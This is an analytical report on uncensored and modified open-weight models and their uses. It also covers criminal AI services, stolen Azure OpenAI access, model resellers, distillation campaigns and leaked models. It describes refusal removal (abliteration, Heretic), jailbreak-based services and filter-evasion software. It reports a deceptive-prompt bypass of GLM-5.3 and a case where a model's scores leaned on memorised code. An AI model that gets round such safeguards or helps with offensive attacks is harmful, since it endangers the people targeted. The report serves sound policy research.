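Most of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. Including copies more than triples Garcia and colleagues' own figure, and a listing of abliterated models leaves out models modified by fine-tuning. The sources also counted at different dates, and the numbers were rising quickly.

Weidmann's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. At Garcia and colleagues' monthly rates, people would have made roughly 800 original models with Heretic by early March. Weidmann's total may include later models and copies, but he also has a reason to make his tool sound popular.

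His 13 million downloads average about 3,700 per model. Downloads can overstate the number of users, because a hobbyist may try a dozen models in an evening, and a server that fetches the file again whenever it restarts can add hundreds of downloads a year. They can also understate it, because a companion app can serve thousands of customers from one downloaded file. Hugging Face's totals also miss copies on other sites, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had spread to five other large platforms.

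### What people use them for

Modified models usually run on their users' own machines, where nobody else can see the requests, so researchers have studied the applications that people build with them. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. General chatbots made up 37% of these, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. The applications included 92 for sexual role-play or stories and nine dedicated malware generators.

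The study classifies 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classifies the other 75% as ambiguous and none as plainly legitimate, not even the programs that process documents, so the figures don't show that the other 75% are legitimate. Again, no human checked the classifications.

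Most of these applications probably have few users, since together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), an average of seven each. Public code also gives a skewed picture because it leaves out uses such as a security company's internal tool or a person chatting with a model at home.

Lin and colleagues also searched seven directories of AI tools and identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Their services included erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, and help with hacking and malicious code. One companion site, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. This at least shows that some people will pay for sexual role-play, which fits the evidence from Replika and OpenRouter.

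Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling as "cybercriminal activities", along with hacking and malicious code. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse, which is a serious crime in most countries, but erotic fiction about adults is legal in many of them. The paper's totals for abuse therefore include people who wanted legal material that a commercial chatbot wouldn't write.

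WXXI News reports that people on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models, and that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack with explosives. When a member of a cybercrime forum asked how to get an AI model to make scam calls, another recommended Heretic. WXXI also describes legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. These anecdotes are evidence that each kind of use exists, or at least that people claim it does, but we can't tell from them whether malware accounts for 1% of use or 20%.

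### How much capability a modified model keeps

A modified model can be worse than a leading commercial one because the modification damaged it or because the original was weaker to begin with. The damage can be small, at least when experts modify the model. Anthropic's researchers tested this on GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used to investigate the intrusion it suffered, and published the results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

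According to ITmedia's Japanese article *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, the modified model refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of requests in three standard sets of harmful prompts. It did as well as the original on science questions and scored only a few per cent lower on some of the cybersecurity tests. The modification cost about $4,400 in computing, though press accounts differ on whether that figure is for GLM-5.3 or the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

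Jailbreaks can do far more damage to a model's abilities. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić et al., 2025) found that some cut accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 92%. A person with a well-modified model avoids that loss and doesn't have to trick the model again in every conversation. But the average modified model, which an amateur may have made in minutes with an automatic tool, is probably worse than Anthropic's result suggests. If Sokhansanj's figure is typical, such models still fail to comply with about a quarter of unsafe requests.

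### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers often measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by the lag, the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open one that performs about as well. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag at four to seven months for cybersecurity. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

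AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also used simulated company networks, including one where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

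The lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the capability measured and the method used. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on outside data, estimated a lag of four to eight months for AI capabilities in general. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cybersecurity, CAISI estimated four months, the same as AISI.

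A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved sharply. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The institute warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match those jumps. Later tests by several organisations provide mixed evidence on whether they have.

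| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | Kimi K3: 32% | Leading American models: 76% | AISI and CAISI |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| Taking control of a program through a flaw | GLM-5.3: 4% of tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% | Anthropic |
| Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 | Irregular |

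The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was well behind the leading American models. GLM-5.3 came out in August and performed about as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. It was much weaker than GPT-6 Astra in tests by Irregular, an AI security company, although the two models did not face identical scenarios. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the US government estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the leading American models.

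The choice of comparison therefore changes *r*, the relative capability of the substitute. GLM-5.3's *r* is about 0.9 on complete exploits against Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld in April, but only about 0.3 on Irregular's scenarios against Astra, the strongest model of September. Restricting Mythos Preview no longer withholds much from someone who can run GLM-5.3, while restricting Astra still withholds a lot. The restriction on Mythos Preview did withhold a lot for more than four months, during which defenders in Project Glasswing used the model to find a great many flaws.

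Some of these scores may overstate what the models can do with unfamiliar software. In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had often seen the original code in training, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Memorisation would help much less with a company's private code. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it may affect the comparison between open and closed models less than it affects the scores themselves.

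### Official versions that already comply

For hacking, a user may not need a modified model. Z.ai's official release of GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. The safety organisation SaferAI found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test on it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

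Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, however, says that the official GLM-5.3 refuses about as often as Anthropic's models. Both reports can be right, because they concern different requests. Standard sets of harmful prompts consist largely of plainly objectionable questions, which most developers train their models to decline. Irregular gave the model technical work in a simulated network, where each step looks like ordinary security testing. Someone who wants help attacking a network may therefore be satisfied with the official version, while someone who wants a story it refuses to write may look for a modified one.

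Biology seems to fall in between. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked some sensitive biology questions, but fewer than American models' safeguards did. It also found that users who ran GLM-5.2 on private hardware could bypass its safeguards.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models, which lose customers to cheaper open ones, and it was preparing to go public when it published the report on GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware raises this possible motive but acknowledges that it is speculating. The report's main claim about capability has outside support. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity, and Irregular had never recorded a stronger result from an open-weight model. Neither sells a rival chatbot, although CAISI is part of the American government, which has its own reasons to worry about Chinese technology.

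The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, and report that the same attacks failed against Claude. The 100% comes from a version whose refusals they had removed, which outsiders can't do to Claude. This difference between open and closed models is real, but it would apply to any open-weight model, however carefully trained. The 64% is better evidence about Z.ai's own choices, because that technique required only a deceptive prompt. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

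### Cost and hardware

Tom's Hardware considers expense the greatest obstacle to misuse. GLM-5.3 needs about 306 gigabytes of memory just to hold its weights, and the article suggests using eight high-end processors, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. Generating 100 million tokens on rented processors would take eleven and a half days and cost about $8,400.

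That estimate assumes the machines produce one stream of text at a time. A commercial service spreads the cost by handling many at once. AISI calculated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far, cost $85. In one of Anthropic's experiments, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two published flaws into a working attack for $20.40. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work.

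A lone amateur is therefore unlikely to run a modified GLM-5.3 at home, but could use the official version cheaply through Z.ai, which can monitor its service. A criminal group could rent the hardware and share a modified version among many customers, making each attack far cheaper than Tom's Hardware suggests.

The models that people usually modify are much smaller. Garcia and colleagues found that 41% of the pages they counted held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on a good laptop. These models are suitable for role-play or a scam email, but they are far less capable than the large models in the hacking tests. The count of thousands of modified models and the four-month lag therefore don't show that thousands of nearly leading models are in circulation without refusals.

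### Whether restrictions create the demand

In one sense restrictions create this demand, because nobody would remove refusals from a model that had none. Weidmann told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which he thinks produces a "stifling intellectual climate". So at least one of the most influential people in this field is responding directly to restrictions.

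Some businesses also expect customers to pay for fewer refusals. Venice.ai sells access to 144 AI models, including mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It commissioned the creator of the popular Dolphin models to make a model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests, and sells it for $0.20 per million input tokens. Because Venice sells both kinds, convenience doesn't explain why a customer would choose this model over a mainstream one, but a low price might. Garcia and colleagues give no sales figures.

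Price and privacy also attract people to open-weight models, as they do for role-play. AISI adds that users can adapt the models, and that the developer can't change or withdraw a model someone depends on. These are reasons to choose open weights over a commercial service, but they don't explain why someone would choose a modified model over the original, which is just as cheap and private.

Comparing use of an open-weight model with use of its modified version would come closer to isolating the effect of refusals. Suppose 90,000 people use the original model and 10,000 use the modified version. Price and privacy could explain why all 100,000 chose open weights, while refusals would probably explain why 10,000 of them chose the modified version. Even then, those 10,000 may have been avoiding the refusals of the original open-weight model. They might never have considered Claude or ChatGPT,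 in which case loosening the restrictions on those products would not lead them to switch.

Some people also use a modified model mainly because it is easy to install. The Dolphin family powers 30% of the applications that Garcia and colleagues found, which they attribute mostly to its inclusion in Ollama, a free program that can download and run a model with one command. A programmer who wants to sort invoices may have picked a familiar name from Ollama's list. That could explain some of the document-processing programs, although a lawyer with case files about violent crimes would have good reason to avoid refusals.

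The timing of the growth also suggests that ease of use contributed to it. Before Heretic appeared in November 2025, producers published about 89 original modified models a month. Afterwards, they published about 338 a month. Heretic accounted for none of the models published in October and more than half of those published in November. Growth in applications began earlier, in mid-2025, as Ollama matured. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Garcia and colleagues do not connect either increase to tighter restrictions. Many people probably already wanted such models and started to make or use them when doing so became easier.

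The available figures don't show whether restrictions drive the demand for modified models. If they do, stricter open-weight models should be modified sooner or more often than permissive ones. Weidmann said he had removed refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, but with a tool this fast, strict models could hardly be modified much sooner than permissive ones. Another producer modified 72 model families in 79 days, which looks more like an attempt to modify everything than a choice based on how often each model refused.

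Garcia and colleagues conclude that producers choose which models to modify mostly according to what is widely available. The share of new modified models and copies based on Chinese originals rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these derive from Alibaba's popular Qwen family. The recent Chinese models in the hacking tests refused very little, which is some evidence that strictness is not the main reason people modify models. But those tests covered only a few models, and a model that helps with hacking may still refuse sexual or political requests.

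To test the idea properly, researchers would have to measure how often each model refused at release, then compare models of similar size and popularity to see how soon modified versions appeared and what share of downloads they received. Garcia and colleagues did not measure how strict the original models were. The evidence so far suggests that people want modified versions because of refusals, but that the available tools and the original model's popularity explain the number of versions much better than refusals do.

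### Takedowns

Hugging Face doesn't screen for uncensored models before people publish them and acts only when a user reports one, according to Lin and colleagues. Removing a reported model has limited effect because others have usually copied it by then. Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, and the 192 originals from one account, huihui-ai, had about 1,800 in total. The copies are under different accounts, in different file formats and often on other platforms.

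Most people who make copies don't modify models themselves. Only 24% of producers also publish copies, and Garcia and colleagues saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. The largest account for copies, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and automates much of the work. So if a producer loses an account or loses interest, the model remains available from people who may never have spoken to its maker.

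Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Removing those accounts would affect far more files than removing three ordinary producers, since 61% of ordinary producers had published only one model. One of the three accounts, Triangle104, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data, but Garcia and colleagues say the 936 copies it had published persist elsewhere.

Even if Hugging Face removed all three accounts, about 3,900 copies and the originals would remain on the site, and people would keep whatever they had already saved. Another volunteer could take over the work, because compressing a model is routine. Removing the accounts would also hurt legitimate users, since one of them holds more than 26,000 models, of which the study counted only 364 as copies of modified ones.

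Weidmann is trying to make sure that his tool stays available if platforms remove abliterated models. GitHub, where he publishes it, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports illegal attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value. Licences haven't stopped misuse. Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5% of the open models behind the web applications they studied were being used in ways that broke their licences.

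### Controls before release

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, demonstrate abliterated models. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily available the software was on "kind of the black market". In fact it is on public websites, under account names that anyone can look up. This makes it easier to regulate the sites by law, but a ban on hosting would also affect security researchers and novelists, and would do little about files on private computers or foreign sites.

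The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that platforms could limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Such a rule might cover a malware generator, but it would be hard to apply to most modified models, which are general chatbots with their refusals removed. The report also recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before releasing it.

Developers have the most control before release, when they can still withhold the weights. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company does not release models it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the danger. Google said that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch, and called abliteration a known technical challenge for all open models. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which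 is more durable than teaching a model to refuse. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warns that this could make a model too naive to notice when someone is using it maliciously.

In August 2026, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The version it then released refused none of Irregular's attacks.

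## Criminal services, stolen access and leaked models

Running a modified model takes hardware and some patience, so some people pay a criminal for a ready-made service instead. Others want a leading closed model and reach it through a stolen account or an unofficial reseller. Some of them want to avoid refusals, while others live in a country the developer doesn't serve, want a lower price, or don't want to give their name. Looser safeguards might win back people who are avoiding refusals, but wouldn't help someone who can't open an account.

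### What criminal services sell

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of criminal AI services. The researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for advertisements posted between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 advertisements for 14 services. All 14 offered to write malicious code, and ten also offered phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money.

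The researchers obtained nine of the services and paid for seven. None of the nine contained a new model. The table shows what buyers got and what share of the responses to requests for malicious code would compile, as a program must before it can run.

| Service | Price | What the buyer got | Code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI's older Davinci-003 | 65% |
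| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's older Davinci-002 | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak prompt | 29% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | A modified version of Llama 2 | 21% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak prompt | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 5% |

Six of the nine passed their customers' requests to OpenAI's models. Evil-GPT, DarkGPT and WolfGPT used older models that would write malicious code without a jailbreak, so anyone with an OpenAI account could have got much the same answers directly. Their customers were presumably paying for convenience or anonymity, or didn't know what they were buying. Price was also a poor guide to quality, since BadGPT cost $120 a month but did much worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

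Some of the other five services appear to have defrauded their buyers. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically, and received nothing. Some sellers suspected the researchers of working against them, but this is less likely to explain the missing access when delivery was supposed to be automatic. Users of criminal forums reported the same experience with WormGPT, and complained of scams involving FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD. Including DarkBERT and DarkBARD, as many as five of the 14 services may have taken money and delivered nothing.

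WormGPT was also the most famous of these services. The security company SlashNext had warned that criminals were using it for email fraud. SlashNext sells protection against such fraud, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the threat. Lin and colleagues could not confirm that WormGPT worked.

Counting advertisements also overstates the size of the market. One seller had posted 11 of the 25 advertisements. In March 2024, 24 of the advertisements were still online, although only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked.

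Lin and colleagues found far more free tools than paid ones. On Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people share chatbots, they identified 198 that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites. All but two ran on commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic, mostly GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots there. This suggests demand for avoiding refusals, but most of these users were still using a restricted model whose restrictions had partly failed, so its developer could still have blocked more of their requests with a better classifier. Even with the jailbreaks, the chatbots refused about half of the requests for phishing websites on ethical grounds.

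### Earnings, quality and closures

Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023 and valued them at $28,325. That total seems too high, because they valued 0.24 bitcoin at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, when bitcoin was trading at around $30,000 or less. At the prices of the time, the payments were worth roughly $11,000 in total. Either amount is small for the best-known product in the market, and some customers probably got nothing for their money.

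The products that arrived were weak. The researchers asked the nine services to write programs exploiting two known flaws in a call-centre system. The services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked on that system. A few worked on a training platform with deliberately simple flaws, so the services could produce a generic attack but not adapt it to a particular target.

The phishing material did no better. In a test, 83 Americans recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails and 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. For phishing websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Participants also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails, and none of the emails showed a sender's address, so the exact percentages wouldn't apply to a real inbox. But criminals who paid for these services seem to have got less convincing text than others were already writing without them.

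Lin and colleagues also compared the services' output with 71 reported phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing web pages, and found no close match. This is weak evidence that the services aren't used in real attacks, because a language model rarely produces the same email twice.

All these results come from models that are several years old. A service that jailbreaks a current model, or rents out a modified version of a recent open-weight one, could be much more dangerous.

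Developers had some power over the market. When OpenAI withdrew Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. BadGPT and EscapeGPT disappeared when their websites shut down, and WormGPT's seller announced its closure, blaming media pressure. The free chatbots lasted better. About three-quarters were still available in March 2024, after the researchers had reported them to Poe and FlowGPT in late 2023.

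More recent evidence suggests that paid services face competition from free models. In a 2025 study, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. The main uses were erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, and shared scripts for doing so. The two studies covered different forums and counted different things, so comparing 25 listings with 32 doesn't measure growth.

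### Stolen accounts and Storm-2139

The most detailed public case of stolen access involves a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), its members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. They then resold that access at several levels of service and price.

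Stolen credentials weren't enough for many buyers, because Azure's filters check both prompts and results for sexual, violent and hateful content, and only customers Microsoft has approved can fully control them. The group therefore also supplied software for getting round the filters, with instructions. Its customers mostly made sexual images, including some of celebrities who hadn't consented. Microsoft alleges that the group produced thousands of harmful images, and that some members also had stolen keys for Google's services.

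These buyers were avoiding refusals, but others apparently weren't. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) lists seven users by number. Four allegedly made intimate images of celebrities without consent. The other three entered Microsoft's systems but don't appear to have made anything its terms forbid, so they may have just wanted free, cheap or anonymous access. Seven people are too few to estimate what share of users wanted to avoid refusals, and Microsoft probably looked hardest for the worst offenders. One tip to its lawyers mentioned a service with more than 3,500 users, but the company suspected that several people who sent tips were members trying to blame one another.

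Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website that was central to the operation. When the case became public in January, people on the group's channels speculated about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators in several countries.

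Microsoft presents the quarrels inside the group as evidence that the lawsuit disrupted and deterred it. The stolen credentials belonged to Microsoft's customers, whom the company needed to reassure. The messages show that some members were frightened, but not that the group's buyers stopped making the images. A buyer who lost access to Azure could have switched to an open-weight image model.

### Resellers in blocked countries

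Many people use unofficial resellers for ordinary work. OpenAI doesn't offer its programming interface in China, Russia or Iran, and researchers elsewhere may struggle with the price or the accepted forms of payment. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", their term for resellers that claim to pass requests to the official models.

The researchers started with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model through a programming interface, 21 used at least one of these resellers. A wider search found 187 papers that used 17 resellers, most of them papers from places such as China where developers restrict access. These customers wanted a model for their research, and nothing suggests that they were trying to avoid refusals. The researchers found these academics through their published code, so resellers'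 other customers may have different motives.

Buyers know little about who runs these services. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether resellers supplied the models they advertised. They bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers, sent each of the 24 combinations a set of questions designed to identify the model, and compared the responses with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but differed from it noticeably.

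The method seems accurate enough for this result to be meaningful. In tests on systems the researchers had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged a genuine one 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 genuine resold models would produce fewer than one false flag on average.

Six of the 11 mismatches are stronger evidence of fraud than the rest, because the model supplied matched a cheaper or weaker one than the customer had ordered. For example, two resellers' "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4, a small open-weight model that costs far less to run. In four other cases the model matched a newer or larger one than ordered, and in one it matched an earlier version of the same model. A dishonest seller has little reason to supply something better, so some of those cases may be careless labelling or confusion between closely related models.

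Passing the identity check didn't guarantee good answers either. All three resellers passed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on a test of medical knowledge the resold versions scored about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why. A student using one of these services to compare models, or a doctor using it to check a diagnosis, could be badly misled.

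The resold models weren't consistently less restricted. With one kind of jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 through official access, and between 0.67 and 0.68 through the resellers. In a few other tests, the resold models gave slightly more harmful answers than the official ones. Somebody who wanted fewer refusals would have had little reason to choose a reseller. The resellers' customers would return to the official models if the developer served their country, accepted their payment method or charged less, but not if it only removed refusals.

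### Copying a model through its answers

Companies can use the same kind of reseller to copy a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, citing national security.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic thinks it wanted |
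|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, data analysis, and use of computers and other tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools |

Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, because each request could look innocent on its own. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Resellers also mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers, and one network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within a day.

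The alleged copying had little to do with refusals, since Claude readily helps with programming and data analysis. Some of DeepSeek's requests even seemed intended to add restrictions. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways Chinese censors would accept, and Anthropic thinks it wanted to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

These are one company's allegations against its competitors. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attribution of the campaigns, citing network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. But it didn't publish the underlying records, and it used the case to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and normal industry practice. The fraudulent accounts and the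 breach of Anthropic's terms are easier to condemn than training one model on another's answers, a common technique that developers regularly use on their own models.

Anthropic also claims that copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, but reports no test of this. The claim is plausible, because training on Claude's answers doesn't reproduce its classifiers, and millions of answers about programming contain few refusals for a model to learn from. However, the company making the copy can add its own safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a later model, has weak refusals, but these may have nothing to do with copying.

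If the allegations are right, rival developers copied Claude's abilities despite a limit on who can use it, and some of those abilities may now be in open-weight models that anyone can modify. People who leave Claude to misuse AI elsewhere would then have a better substitute, even though the companies that copied Claude weren't trying to misuse it.

Preventing this also requires legitimate users, such as students and researchers, to prove more about themselves. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often.

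### Leaked models

In October 2022, intruders took source code and model weights from NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and making images, and copies spread online. In early March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA models to approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public forum, and neither company could recall its files.

Meta's arrangement resembled today's vetted access, except that approved researchers received the weights themselves, so a single careless or disloyal recipient could leak them. People soon built on the LLaMA models. For example, Pygmalion-13B, which Lin and colleagues found behind two of the free malicious chatbots, is a LLaMA model further trained on sexual material, though it isn't clear from this whether its makers started from a leaked copy. Meta let the public download the next generation, Llama 2, that July, so the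 leak gave people an open model of this kind only a few months early.

In April 2026 several news outlets reported unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, a small group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company, helped the group locate the model. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access at the time of the report.

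The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the access to the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, while *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) puts it a few days later. In a statement that neither confirmed nor denied the details, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

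If the reports are accurate, a safety restriction created this demand, because ordinary customers couldn't get Mythos Preview at any price. Little or no harm may have followed, because the group showed restraint. But a criminal could have got in the same way, even though Anthropic had given access to only about 50 organisations at the time. Vetting those organisations wasn't enough, since the group reportedly got in through a contractor.

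The reports describe people using the model on systems that Anthropic or its supplier controlled, and none of them mentions stolen weights. Anthropic could still close the accounts, examine what the group had asked and change how suppliers connect. Meta could do none of this once LLaMA was on the internet.
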